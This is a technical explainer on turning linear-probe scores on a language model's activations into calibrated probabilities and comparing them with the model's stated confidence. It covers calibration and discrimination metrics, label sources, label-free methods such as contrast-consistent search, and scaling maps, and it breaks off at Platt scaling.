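# Converting probe activations into probabilities comparable with an AI's stated confidence

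## What a probe outputs and what a stated confidence is

When asked, a large language model will state how likely its answer is to be right, for example by writing "70 percent", "likely", or 0.7 between a pair of tags. This is the model's stated confidence, which many papers call verbalized or verbal confidence. People who can inspect the numbers the model computes on the way to its answer can also use a probe, a small classifier that takes those numbers and returns a score that should be higher when the answer is more likely to be right. The two are not directly comparable, because the probe's score does not start out as a probability and the stated confidence may not match how often the model is right.

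Suppose an AI has worked through a set of experiments and reports, with 70 percent confidence, that a certain effect is real. Someone deciding whether to rely on that number would want to check it against something else, because redoing the work would take weeks and asking the AI whether it is sure only produces another answer from the same source. It is reasonable to doubt the number. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) studied Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a model trained to predict news events, and found that the forecasts it stated at 0.75 came true 44 percent of the time.

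Suppose a model answers a question and writes that it is 70 percent confident, and a probe on the same model returns a score of 2.0. These two numbers alone are not enough to tell whether the score agrees with the 70 percent or corresponds to a higher or lower probability.

### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual design, the transformer, as a running sum, in which each layer computes an update for the vector at each token position and adds it to that vector. Each layer's attention block brings in information from earlier positions, and the rest of the layer works on each position separately.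 After the last layer, a final matrix converts the vector at the last position into one number for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns those numbers into probabilities. The program samples the next token from these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

An activation is the vector at one layer for one token. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) takes activations from 33, 37 and 25 layers of its three models, counting the vectors that enter the first layer as a layer. Each activation holds 4,096 numbers in two of the models and 2,880 in the third. In the model with 33 layers of activations, a 200-token answer produces about 27 million numbers, and a probe has to reduce some selection of them to one.

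### From activation to score

Alain and Bengio (2016) introduced the name "probe" in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, while working on image-recognition networks. They fitted a simple classifier to the output of each layer and compared the classifiers to thermometers placed throughout the network. Training a probe adjusts only the probe and leaves the model frozen, just as a thermometer can be adjusted without changing the temperature it measures.

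The common form is the linear probe:

s = w·h + b

Here h is the activation and w is a list of weights of the same length. The dot product w·h multiplies each entry of h by its weight and adds up the results, b is a constant, and s is the probe score, also called the logit. To get a number between 0 and 1, one passes the score through the sigmoid function:

σ(s) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

The logistic function converts a score of 0 to a probability of 0.50, a score of −2.0 to 0.12, and the example's score of 2.0 to 0.88. Taking the natural logarithm of the odds recovers the score.

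*Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) uses this recipe to estimate confidence, training a separate probe for each layer to predict whether the answer is correct. Each probe takes h from the last token of the prompt that asks the model about its confidence. Other probes combine many tokens. For example, *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) defines a linear probe as the average of w·h over all the tokens in a text. Probes can also use more complex classifiers, but small neural networks did no better than linear probes in the confidence-distillation paper or in *On Calibration of Large Language Models*.

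The weights come from training on correctness labels, which record whether each answer was right. Sarfati and colleagues use the standard loss, which is −log p for a right answer and −log(1 − p) for a wrong one, where p is the probability the probe gave the answer. The loss for a wrong answer is therefore about 4.6 if the probe gave it 0.99, and about 0.9 if the probe gave it 0.60. Training adjusts the weights to make the average loss small.

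### Why 0.88 is not yet a probability

Whether a probe's output matches the model's stated confidence depends on the scale of w and b, which has no effect on how the probe ranks answers. Doubling both doubles every score before the sigmoid. This squares the odds, so an output of 0.70 (odds of 7 to 3) becomes about 0.84 (49 to 9). In the running example, doubling w and b raises the score from 2.0 to 4.0 and the output from 0.88 to 0.98. Halving them instead lowers the score to 1.0 and the output to 0.73, close to the stated confidence of 0.70. The gap between the original 0.88 and the stated 0.70 therefore doesn't, on its own, show that the model is underconfident.

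Training pushes a probe's scores towards the right scale, because the loss above goes up if they are too spread out or too bunched. With enough data, and if the true odds follow a linear rule, the trained probe lands near that scale. But in *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence*, Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) proved that logistic regression, the method behind a linear probe, is over-confident at every level above 0.5 even when the data come from a logistic model and there are many more examples than weights. The excess confidence is roughly proportional to d/n, where d is the number of weights and n the number of labelled examples, so ten times as many labels shrink it to about a tenth.

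Probes often have more weights than labelled answers to train on. With 4,096 weights and, say, 3,000 labelled answers, some choice of w will almost always score every right answer in the training set above every wrong one. The loss then keeps falling as the weights grow without limit, and the outputs on new answers pile up near 0 and 1. People who train probes limit this by penalising large weights (regularisation) or stopping the training early, but the scale of the score then depends on a setting that someone picked. Bai and colleagues point out that the best penalty for accuracy may not be the best for calibration. Their theorem assumes normally distributed inputs and no penalty, so its exact numbers probably do not transfer to activations. The over-confidence it predicts is more likely to carry over, since they also saw it in experiments on real data.

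Raw probe outputs are not always far off. Sarfati and colleagues found one probe design whose uncorrected outputs matched the observed frequencies fairly well, and another, trained on the same labels, that was persistently over-confident. The formula for s doesn't distinguish the two cases, so one has to compare the outputs with labelled answers and, if they are off, fit a calibration map, a function that turns scores into probabilities.

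### Stated confidence is generated text

Researchers ask for confidence in several ways. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, used three prompts. In one, the model chooses from ten verbal classes, from "No chance" (0.0 to 0.1) to "Almost certain" (0.9 to 1.0), and the researchers use the midpoint of the class when they need a number. In the other two, the model gives an integer from 0 to 100 or a single digit from 0 to 9. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) also uses a scale from 0 to 100, with 70 described in the prompt as "moderately confident"; a program then finds the integer in the reply and divides it by 100. In the forecasting study, the model reasons first, writes its answer between answer tags, and then writes a number between 0 and 1 in a probability tag. The prompt also describes a scoring rule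 that deducts points for misplaced confidence.

Whatever the format, a model generates its stated confidence through the same next-token process as the rest of its reply. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) asks the model for a confidence from 0% to 100% but, instead of using a written reply, records the probability the model gives to each possible continuation, "0%", "1%" and so on up to "100%". Developers can train a model so that the answers it gives 70% confidence are right 70% of the time, but the next-token process doesn't guarantee this.

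Stated confidence shows signs of habit. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) asked six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro (both since superseded), for an integer from 0 to 100. Each model used only 15 to 28 of the 101 values, and its three most common values made up 78 to 92 percent of its replies. Gemini wrote exactly 100 for 68 percent of the questions and was right on 79 percent of those. For a model like that, "70" is an unusual reply and "73" is even more unusual.

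*Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) reports tests of five small Qwen2.5 models. When the models stated their confidence on a 0-to-100 scale, 13,121 of 15,000 replies were 90 or higher. The models could also choose to answer or pass, with one point for a right answer, minus two for a wrong one and zero for a pass. Under these rules, answering has a higher expected score than passing when the chance of being right is above two thirds. Yet the models passed on 27 percent of the questions for which they stated a confidence of 90 or more. It is hard to interpret both the stated confidence and the pass as reports of the same underlying probability.

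### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration is agreement between probabilities and frequencies. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) defines it as a share p of the answers with confidence p being right, for every p from 0 to 1. For example, ten answers at 0.7 are perfectly calibrated if seven of them are right (Lane, 2025, *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*). A single answer at 0.7 is either right, which makes the number 0.3 too low, or wrong, which makes it 0.7 too high. Calibration can therefore only be judged over a collection of answers, and nobody can say whether the "70 percent" in the running example was correct in that one instance.

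Discrimination is a different property. It is how well a number ranks right answers above wrong ones, whatever the number's scale. The ten invented answers below show how the two properties differ. The model states 70 percent confidence for each, and the answer in the eighth row has the running example's score of 2.0.

| Answer | Probe score s | σ(s) | Stated confidence | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
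| 1 | 3.9 | 0.98 | 0.70 | right |
| 2 | 3.5 | 0.97 | 0.70 | right |
| 3 | 3.2 | 0.96 | 0.70 | right |
| 4 | 2.9 | 0.95 | 0.70 | right |
| 5 | 2.8 | 0.94 | 0.70 | right |
| 6 | 2.6 | 0.93 | 0.70 | right |
| 7 | 2.4 | 0.92 | 0.70 | right |
| 8 | 2.0 | 0.88 | 0.70 | wrong |
| 9 | 1.8 | 0.86 | 0.70 | wrong |
| 10 | 1.7 | 0.85 | 0.70 | wrong |

The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Sarfati and colleagues explain it as how often you would win a bet that a randomly drawn right answer has a higher number than a randomly drawn wrong one, with ties counting as half a win. The table contains 21 such pairs. The probe gives the right answer the higher number in every pair, so its AUROC is 1. The stated confidence is tied in every pair, so its AUROC is 0.5, which is chance. Doubling w and b doesn't change which answer in a pair has the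 higher number, so AUROC stays the same.

Expected calibration error, or ECE, measures the scale. One sorts the answers into bins by confidence, usually ten or fifteen of equal width, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps in proportion to the number of answers in the bin:

ECE = sum over bins of (n/N) × |accuracy − average confidence|

where n is the number of answers in the bin and N the total. Seven of the probe's outputs fall between 0.9 and 1.0, with an average of 0.95 and an accuracy of 1, a gap of 0.05. The other three average about 0.86 with an accuracy of 0. The ECE is 0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.86, or about 0.29, which is terrible. The stated confidence has an ECE of exactly 0.

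A reliability diagram plots the same bins, with average confidence on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical axis, so a calibrated source's points lie on the diagonal. The stated confidence gives one point, on the diagonal at 0.70. The probe gives two points, one slightly above the diagonal and one far below it. Guo and colleagues warn that the diagram does not show how many answers each point represents, so a point far from the diagonal may be based on only a few.

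The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the probability and the outcome, coded 1 for right and 0 for wrong. Lower is better, and giving 0.5 every time scores 0.25. The score depends on both properties, and statisticians can split it into parts that measure each one separately. In the table, the probe scores 0.226 and the stated confidence 0.210, so the probe does slightly worse even though it ranks the answers perfectly and the stated confidence is the same for every answer.

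The column of identical 0.70s has the more serious fault, because no rule applied to it can pick out the three wrong answers. The probe's column could be repaired completely, at least on these ten answers, by a rule that turns every output above 0.90 into 1 and the rest into 0.

Real measurements are less extreme. Kumaran and colleagues report results for Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, on about 8,000 trivia questions. Its stated confidence had an ECE of 0.12 and an AUROC of 0.71 with the ten verbal classes, compared with 0.16 and 0.73 with the 0-to-100 scale. The numeric format was worse calibrated but slightly better at ranking.

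ECE can mislead when it is reported alone. Ghosh and colleagues compared stated confidence, after mapping it to probabilities, with self-consistency, the share of a model's repeated answers to a question that agree with each other. On 842 questions, of which the models got 28 percent right, stated confidence had about half the ECE (0.033 against 0.068) but a worse Brier score (0.171 against 0.147). Stated confidence stayed close to the base rate, the overall share of right answers, like the column of 0.70s in the table. ECE also depends on the binning. For a probe on the same questions, it was 0.034 with ten bins and 0.050 with fifteen.

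## Which event the probability is about, and where the labels come from

A probe's probability is the probability of whatever event its training labels record. If the labels record whether each answer was right, an output of 0.7 means a 70% chance that the answer is right. If they record whether the model gave the same answer when asked again, 0.7 means a 70% chance that the model will repeat the answer, right or wrong. Both probes can read the same activations and return a number between 0 and 1, so the output alone doesn't show which event it refers to.

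The probability's meaning also depends on when the probe reads the model's activations. Training with the standard loss pushes the probe's output towards the average label among cases whose activations it can't distinguish. Before the model answers, the activations are the same for a right reply and a wrong reply to the same question. A probe that reads them at that point therefore estimates how often the model gets such questions right, even if each training label describes a single reply.

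### One question, several probabilities

Suppose a model answers one question ten times and states 90 percent confidence each time. Six replies give the same wrong answer, three give the right answer, and one gives a different wrong answer. Assume that these shares are the model's true frequencies. The table shows the value a perfect probe would return for two of the replies, depending on which event its labels record.

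| Event in the labels | Reply with the common wrong answer | Reply with the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| This answer is right | 0 | 1 |
| The model answers this question correctly | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Another reply agrees with this one | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| The replies have low semantic entropy (below 1.0) | 1 | 1 |
| The statement "the answer is ...", completed with this reply, is true | 0 | 1 |
| The model states 80 percent or more | 1 | 1 |

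Real probes fall well short of the 0 and 1 in the top row, and they are weak at ranking different answers to the same question.

Self-consistency for this question is 0.6, the share of the largest group. Semantic entropy is calculated by sorting the replies by meaning and summing −p ln p over all the groups, where p is each group's share of the replies. Here it is 0.90, on a scale from 0 (all ten agree) to 2.30 (all ten differ). Because entropy isn't a probability, researchers who train a probe on it usually split it at a threshold and have the probe predict which side a question falls on. Lowering the threshold from 1.0 to 0.8 would change both 1s in the table to 0s.

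The event "this statement is true" concerns text given to the model, not the model's own replies. In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) fed models paired right and wrong answers from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and trained probes to tell them apart. About half of such texts are true by construction, so the average output of a probe trained on them will be near 0.5, even for a model whose own answers are right 80 percent of the time.

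A probe trained to predict whether the model states a high confidence would return 1 for all ten replies. It would be perfectly calibrated for that event, even though seven of the replies are wrong. Such a probe may help someone study how the model arrives at its stated confidence, but it can't be used to check that confidence, because it was trained to predict that same confidence.

The choice of event also matters in practice. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) compared semantic entropy with a correctness probe on trivia questions, using four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The rank correlation between the two was only 0.34 to 0.54. For Qwen3 4B, many questions had an entropy of about zero, meaning that the sampled replies all agreed, but some of those unanimous answers were wrong. The correctness probe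 often gave the wrong ones a lower probability. Entropy separated right from wrong answers better than the probe did for Llama 3.2 3B (AUROC 0.88 against 0.81), but worse for Qwen3 4B (0.84 against 0.89).

### Confidence in a reply and confidence on a question

*On Calibration of Large Language Models* separates two kinds of calibration. In response calibration, the event is that one particular reply is right. In capability calibration, the confidence should equal the model's expected accuracy on the question. The researchers estimated this accuracy by grading 100 replies to each question. Ten replies would be too few for most purposes, because the standard error for the question above is about 0.14 with ten replies and 0.05 with 100.

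The paper proves how the two are related. For one question with confidence s and expected accuracy μ, it comes down to

average of (s − outcome)² = (s − μ)² + μ(1 − μ)

The left side is the expected Brier score against single replies, and (s − μ)² is the score against the model's accuracy on the question. With μ = 0.3, a confidence of 0.3 scores a perfect 0 against the accuracy but 0.21 against single replies. A confidence of 0.7 scores 0.16 against the accuracy and 0.37 against single replies. The extra 0.21 comes from the randomness of sampling, and anyone comparing the two kinds of score could easily mistake it for miscalibration.

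Which probability is needed depends on the decision. Someone who plans to let the model try four times needs the chance that a single try succeeds, 0.3, to calculate the chance that at least one of the four does, which is 1 − 0.7⁴, or 0.76. Estimating that 0.3 from the correctness of one reply gives either 0 or 1. For Qwen3-8B on a set of mathematics problems with 64 tries, such estimates had a mean squared error of 0.154, compared with 0.013 for a probe trained on expected accuracy. Someone deciding whether to use a reply they already have needs the probability that this particular reply is correct.

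Stated confidence is ambiguous in the same way. A model that gives a number before it starts reasoning can only estimate its chances on the question, while a model that gives one afterwards can take its finished solution into account. Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, trained models to state both. They rewarded the first number for matching the share of right answers over several attempts, and the second for matching whether the one answer given was correct. On mathematics problems, their 7-billion-parameter model's ECE was 52.5 percent lower than that of the best single-number method.

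In the worked example, a model could state 0.3 before reasoning and 0.05 after writing the common wrong answer, and both would be good estimates. A probe on the prompt that returns 0.3 matches the first estimate but gives little information about the second. A gap between a probe's output and a stated 70 percent is a disagreement only if both are about the same event.

### How answers become labels

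Correctness labels need a reference answer and a rule for comparing replies with it. The simplest rule is an exact match. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (Zollo, Wang and Zemel, 2026) used this rule for mathematics, counting a reply as right only if the text in its final answer box was identical to the reference. Under this rule, "0.5" is marked wrong if the reference is "1/2", and a correct solution is marked wrong if it has no box.

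For trivia and science questions they used a looser rule, counting a reply as right if it contained the reference answer or the reference contained it. *BaseCal* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) instead used a second language model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, to judge whether the reply meant the same as the reference. One example in the judge's instructions asks for the names of Barack Obama's children, with "Malia and Sasha" as the reference. The judge is told to mark "Malia" alone as incorrect, but it would pass the looser rule because the reference contains it. The judge is told to mark "Sasha and Malia Obama" as correct, but it would fail the looser rule because the names are in a different order. The same reply can therefore get a different label under a different grading rule, even when the model and the probe are unchanged.

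Tan and colleagues checked 100 of the judge's decisions by hand and disagreed with one. That is reassuring, but with so few decisions checked, the judge's error rate could still be 5 percent. The judge could also give a third grade, "not attempted", and anyone who wants labels of 0 and 1 has to decide what to do with those replies.

Grading errors change the scale itself. Suppose a share p of the answers at some score is right, the grader rejects a share a of the right answers, and it accepts a share b of the wrong ones. The share of answers labelled right is then

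q = p(1 − a) + (1 − p)b

With a = 0.10 and b = 0.02, a true probability of 0.70 becomes 0.64 and a true 0.90 becomes 0.81. A probe calibrated on these labels learns the lower numbers, and more labels from the same grader only make its estimates of those numbers more precise. If the errors are unrelated to the score, the ranking of the answers stays mostly the same. If the grader tends to reject long answers, for example, the probe may learn to score them lower too.

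The same label errors also make an AI whose "70 percent" answers are right 70 percent of the time look overconfident by six points. The problem is worse for the AI that reports an experimental effect with 70 percent confidence, because someone has to establish whether the effect is real before labeling the answer. Running the AI again only shows whether it reaches the same conclusion.

### Why activations alone do not fix the scale

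Without correctness labels, producing calibrated probabilities from activations requires an assumption that connects the activations to the truth. If we have the activations for 1,000 answers but no labels, 700 of the answers might be right, or only 400. A method that uses only the activations gets the same input in both cases, so it returns the same probabilities, which cannot be calibrated in both. It may still rank the answers well, since models do seem to encode something about correctness.

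Logic provides a partial check on calibration without labels. If an AI's stated probabilities average 0.7 for a set of claims and 0.6 for their negations, they are 0.15 too high on average, because exactly one of each pair is true and the two averages should sum to 1. Kato (2026), in *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence*, derives lower bounds on calibration error from such inconsistencies. In tests of four predictors on two datasets, all seven final lower bounds were above zero, ranging from 0.029 to 0.194. Passing the check doesn't establish calibration, because an AI that states 0.7 for every claim and 0.3 for every negation passes even if all the claims are false. Kato therefore interprets a lower bound of zero as "not refuted", which is weaker than "calibrated".

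Three kinds of method nevertheless produce probabilities without correctness labels, and each puts a different assumption in their place.

### Consistency between a statement and its negation

Contrast-consistent search, or CCS, comes from Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. They append "Yes" and "No" to each question, take the model's activations for both versions, and subtract the average "Yes" activation and the average "No" activation from their respective groups. This removes most of the difference made by the word itself. They then train a linear probe with sigmoid outputs p⁺ and p⁻ for the two versions, using the loss

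(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second prevents the probe from returning 0.5 for everything.

Averaged over five models and ten datasets, CCS reached an accuracy of 71.2 percent, compared with 67.2 percent for the models' own answers (after an adjustment to balance them) and 83.7 percent for a probe trained with labels. When Burns and colleagues put wrongly answered questions in front of the prompt, the accuracy of one model's own answers fell from 80.4 to 70.9 percent, while CCS stayed above 82 percent. These are good results for a method without labels, but they measure only accuracy. The loss doesn't determine whether a high output means "true" or "false", so the researchers used the test labels to pick the more accurate reading, though they also describe how this could in principle be done without labels.

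CCS has a more basic problem as a source of calibrated probabilities. A probe that returns 0.7 and 0.3 is perfectly consistent, but the second term of the loss still adds a penalty of 0.09. The penalty falls to 0.0025 at 0.95 and 0.05, and to zero at 1 and 0. Training therefore rewards extreme outputs whether or not they are right, since the loss doesn't use actual outcomes.

CCS assumes that truth is the most prominent feature of the activations that flips between a statement and its negation. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved that the loss can't guarantee that a probe tracks truth, because for any yes-or-no feature of the questions, some probe tracks that feature and has a loss of zero. The proof doesn't show that training would find such a probe, so they also ran experiments. They added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to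 the end of prompts about film reviews, and many of the CCS probes learned to detect which word was added with 100 percent accuracy. When they instead added the opinion of a character called Alice, the probes predicted her opinion rather than whether the review was positive. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) also treats the prominence of knowledge as an implicit assumption of CCS.

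Even a modest number of labels helps. On TruthfulQA, Cho and colleagues got AUROCs of 0.80 to 0.97 from probes trained on labels across 11 models, but only 0.51 to 0.62 from features that used no labels. For GPT-2, an old and small model, 25 labelled examples were enough for an AUROC of 0.69.

### A base model as the reference

Companies first train a base model to predict text, then post-train it to follow instructions and give answers that people like. Post-training often makes models overconfident, and Tan and colleagues use the base model to undo this. In the direct version, they feed the post-trained model's answer to the base model and average the probabilities it gives to the answer's tokens. In a version that uses less compute, they train a linear map from the post-trained model's final-layer activations to the base model's, and pass the result through the base model's output layer.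 Training this map requires questions and generated answers but no correctness labels.

The assumption is that the base model's average token probability equals the chance that the answer is right. This is not obvious, because a token probability is about wording, and a right answer in unusual words can get a low one. The ECEs for Llama 3.1 8B show how much depends on the dataset:

| Dataset | Model's own token probabilities | Linear map to base model | Base model directly | Rescaled using labels |
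|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| WebQuestions | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.09 |
| Natural Questions | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| SQuAD | 0.53 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.09 |

The method does nearly as well as rescaling with labels on TriviaQA but much worse on the other three datasets. The gap comes from the base model, which is not well calibrated on those questions, since the linear map does almost as well as the base model itself. However, when Tan and colleagues trained the map on one dataset and tested it on another, its ECE hardly changed, while the ECE of rescaling with labels rose by 0.089 on average.

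The assumption seems to fail altogether for reasoning models, which write long chains of thought before they answer. Zollo and colleagues scored the outputs of five Qwen3 models using each model's base version. The average AUROC for each model was between 0.34 and 0.51, whether they scored the answer alone or the whole response. The base models' probabilities were therefore no better than chance at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones, and often worse. They attribute this to the outputs being too different from what the base models learned to predict.

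Kong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration without Ground Truth*, give the general form of the argument. Suppose one predictor assigns 10 percent to half the cases and 70 percent to the other half, averaging 40 percent, and a second predictor always assigns 50 percent. If the second is known to be calibrated, the first must be ten points too low on average, and one can correct it without labels. But if the true rate is 40 percent, the correction adds an error. The correction therefore requires knowing that the second predictor is calibrated, and Kong and colleagues suggest a small labelled set as one way to gather evidence for that.

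The reference can also be a probe. *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (2026) adjusts a confidence score on unlabelled prompts to match the outputs of a probe already trained on correctness labels. The adjusted score approaches the right scale only if the probe's errors average zero at each value of the original score, which the paper notes is not guaranteed.

### Agreement between answers

Zollo and colleagues use agreement between replies as the label, rather than correctness. For each unlabelled question they sample two replies and record a 1 if the answers match and a 0 if they don't. Each record is a very noisy measurement of self-consistency, but it is right on average, so pooling many questions shows how often answers with a given probe score recur when the model is sampled again. They train the probe on some of these records and fit a calibration map on the rest. After that, the method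 needs only one reply per question.

Across 36 combinations of model and dataset, this gave an average ECE of 0.083 against correctness, compared with 0.051 for the same procedure with correctness labels. The gap was small in mathematics (0.046 versus 0.038) and larger in question answering (0.119 versus 0.064). Zollo and colleagues also prove that the calibration error against agreement shrinks towards zero as the number of questions grows, but adding questions does not remove any difference between agreement and correctness.

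In the worked example, a randomly chosen reply agrees with another 46 percent of the time (0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1²), but only 30 percent of the replies are right. On a question where nine replies in ten are right and one is wrong, agreement is 82 percent and accuracy is 90 percent, so agreement understates accuracy. With two questions of this kind for every one like the example, both averages are 70 percent. A probe that couldn't tell the questions apart would return 0.70 for every reply and be calibrated for correctness, but only because the overestimates on one kind of question cancel the underestimates on the other. With equal numbers of each, average agreement would be 64 percent and average accuracy 60 percent.

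The method therefore assumes that, among answers with the same confidence, unanimous mistakes and underrated right answers balance out. It fails when a model keeps making the same mistake, as it might with a common misconception. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Reasoning under Limited Supervision* (2026), which uses agreement to select answers for training, makes the milder assumption that the most common answer is more likely to be right when the samples agree more. That is plausible for many tasks, but it only justifies ranking answers by their chance of being right. Answers with 60 percent agreement could be right half the time or four times in five, and you need labelled answers to find out which.

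## Turning a probe score into a probability

One way to get probabilities from a probe using correctness labels is to train it with a loss that rewards calibrated outputs and read those outputs as probabilities. Another is to fit a calibration map to the scores of a finished probe. Reading the outputs directly takes no extra labels, but it only works if the probe hasn't overfitted its training answers, and overfitting is hard to avoid with thousands of weights.

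### Training the output to be a probability

The log loss (the standard training loss) and the Brier loss (the Brier score used for training) are both lowest on average when the output equals the true chance that the answer is right. Suppose 70 percent of the answers that a probe can't tell apart are right. An output of 0.70 then gives an average Brier loss of 0.21 and an average log loss of 0.61, while an output of 0.90 gives 0.25 and 0.76. The two losses differ mainly at the extremes. A wrong answer with an output of 0.9999 adds 9.2 to the log loss but only 1.0 to the Brier loss, so a few grading errors can dominate the log loss.

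In *Calibrating LLM Judges*, Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025) tested the Brier loss on judge models, which are language models that read two answers to a question, reason about them and pick the better one. The probe estimates the chance that the judge's verdict is correct. It computes w·h + b, where h is the last token's activation in a middle layer, and the researchers clip the result to between 0 and 1 instead of applying a sigmoid. They trained the probe on 4,000 verdicts, half about which answer was correct and half about which answer people preferred. Their prompt tells the judge to express any doubts while it reasons, so the probe may partly pick up on those written doubts.

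The table compares the ECE of the probe and of the judge's stated confidence. The probe was trained on data from the same collection as the correctness questions, but not on JudgeBench or RewardBench.

| Judge | Correctness: probe | Correctness: stated | JudgeBench: probe | JudgeBench: stated | RewardBench: probe | RewardBench: stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 0.075 | 0.174 | 0.119 | 0.188 | 0.145 | 0.038 |
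| Llama 70B | 0.025 | 0.131 | 0.077 | 0.145 | 0.067 | 0.045 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.028 | 0.108 | 0.059 | 0.107 | 0.106 | 0.027 |

The probe does much better on the first two sets and worse on RewardBench, which is easier. Llama 70B gets 89 percent of its verdicts right there, compared with 64 percent on JudgeBench. Radharapu and colleagues attribute the reversal to the probe's low estimates, which understate accuracy on an easy benchmark. They say the judges' usual overconfidence happens to match their high accuracy there.

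They also trained probes with the log loss. For Llama 70B, the Brier loss gave a lower ECE on the correctness questions (0.037 against 0.150) and on JudgeBench (0.062 against 0.218), but a higher one on RewardBench (0.120 against 0.065). A log-loss probe that was simply more confident everywhere would be expected to produce this pattern, so the comparison is only weak evidence that the Brier loss is better in general. It also shows that a proper training loss isn't enough for good calibration, since the log loss rewards true probabilities too and still produced an ECE of 0.15 on familiar questions.

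### Why many dimensions and few labels cause overconfidence

Bai and colleagues' proof that logistic regression is over-confident also explains where the excess comes from. In their model, a list of true weights w* gives the true log-odds of every case, and training finds an approximation ŵ. The approximation has two faults. It is too long, which spreads the scores too widely, and it points in a slightly wrong direction, so part of every score is noise that has nothing to do with the label. Among all cases with score s, the true chance is the average of

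σ(c·s + e), with c = cos θ × |w*| / |ŵ|

Here |w*| and |ŵ| are the lengths of the two weight vectors, θ is the angle between them, and e is normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of |w*| sin θ.

Suppose, as an invented example, that the true weights have length 2, the trained weights have length 3, and cos θ is 0.8. A score of 2.0 gives a raw output of 0.88. The true log-odds of cases with this score average only 0.53 × 2.0, or 1.07, with a standard deviation of 1.2. Averaging the sigmoid over that spread gives a true chance of 0.70. A model that states 70 percent for an answer with this score would be right, and the probe's raw output would be 18 points too high. A score of 4.0 gives a raw output of 0.98 and a true chance of 0.85.

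More dimensions make the direction harder to find, because training has to estimate a weight for each one and the errors add up. Bai and colleagues saw overconfidence even with 25,000 training images of 3,072 numbers each, or about eight images per weight. At that ratio, a probe on activations of 4,096 numbers would need about 33,000 labelled answers. The judge-model study had 4,000 verdicts for Llama 70B, whose activations hold 8,192 numbers.

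Regularisation counters the excess length, usually with a penalty of λ times the sum of the squared weights. *Theoretical characterization of uncertainty in high-dimensional linear classification* (2022) shows that as λ grows, logistic regression goes from overconfident to calibrated to underconfident. The λ that gives calibrated outputs differs only slightly between outputs near 0.6 and those near 0.9, so a single setting can fix most of the range. Choosing the λ with the lowest error or loss on validation data also improved calibration overall. *Expectation consistency for calibration of neural networks* (2023) likewise treats a well-chosen penalty as a remedy for overconfidence in high dimensions. These results come from idealised data, and in practice a penalty chosen on a few hundred answers may be noticeably too large or too small.

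Early stopping has a similar effect, because the weights start small and grow during training. People usually stop when the loss on validation data is lowest. *Rethinking Early Stopping* (2025) splits that loss into calibration error and refinement error, which is the loss that would remain after perfect calibration. The two are typically lowest at different times, so the usual stopping point is a compromise. The paper recommends stopping when refinement error is lowest and fixing the calibration afterwards. For a probe, this means training until it best separates right answers from wrong ones, even if its raw outputs are too extreme, and then correcting their scale with a calibration map.

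The calibration map has to be fitted on answers that the probe didn't train on. An overfitted probe can separate its training answers perfectly, so a map fitted on them would make the outputs even more extreme. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore trains its probes on one split of the data and reserves another for calibration, with a separate map for each probe. Its probes output margins (roughly, distances from a dividing boundary) rather than probabilities, so they couldn't be used without calibration.

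Setting labels aside leaves fewer for training. *Classifier Calibration* (2021), a survey, describes a remedy that John Platt proposed in 1999.

One divides the labelled answers into three parts, trains a probe on two of them, and uses the third to fit a map from the probe's scores to probabilities. Repeating this with each part held out in turn gives three pairs of probe and map, so every label helps both to train probes and to fit a map. The final probability for a new answer is the average of the three pairs' outputs.

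The data should be split by question. In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026) paired each medical question with one right and one wrong answer, and kept both on the same side of the split. If replies to one question landed on both sides, the calibration answers would no longer be new to the probe. Ten replies to one question also carry less information than ten replies to different questions.

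### Maps with one, two or three parameters

The simplest map divides every score by one number, the temperature T:

p = σ(s/T)

Temperature scaling fits T by minimising the log loss on the calibration answers while the probe stays frozen. Setting T = 2 has the same effect as halving w and b, which lowers the probability in the running example from 0.88 to 0.73. The method assumes that the scores are centred in the right place but too spread out or too bunched. A score of 0 always gives a probability of 0.50, and a positive score never gives a lower one, so no temperature can produce the right probability if only 40 percent of the answers with a score of 0.5 are right.

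Platt scaling adds a constant that can shift the scores:

p = σ(a·s + b)

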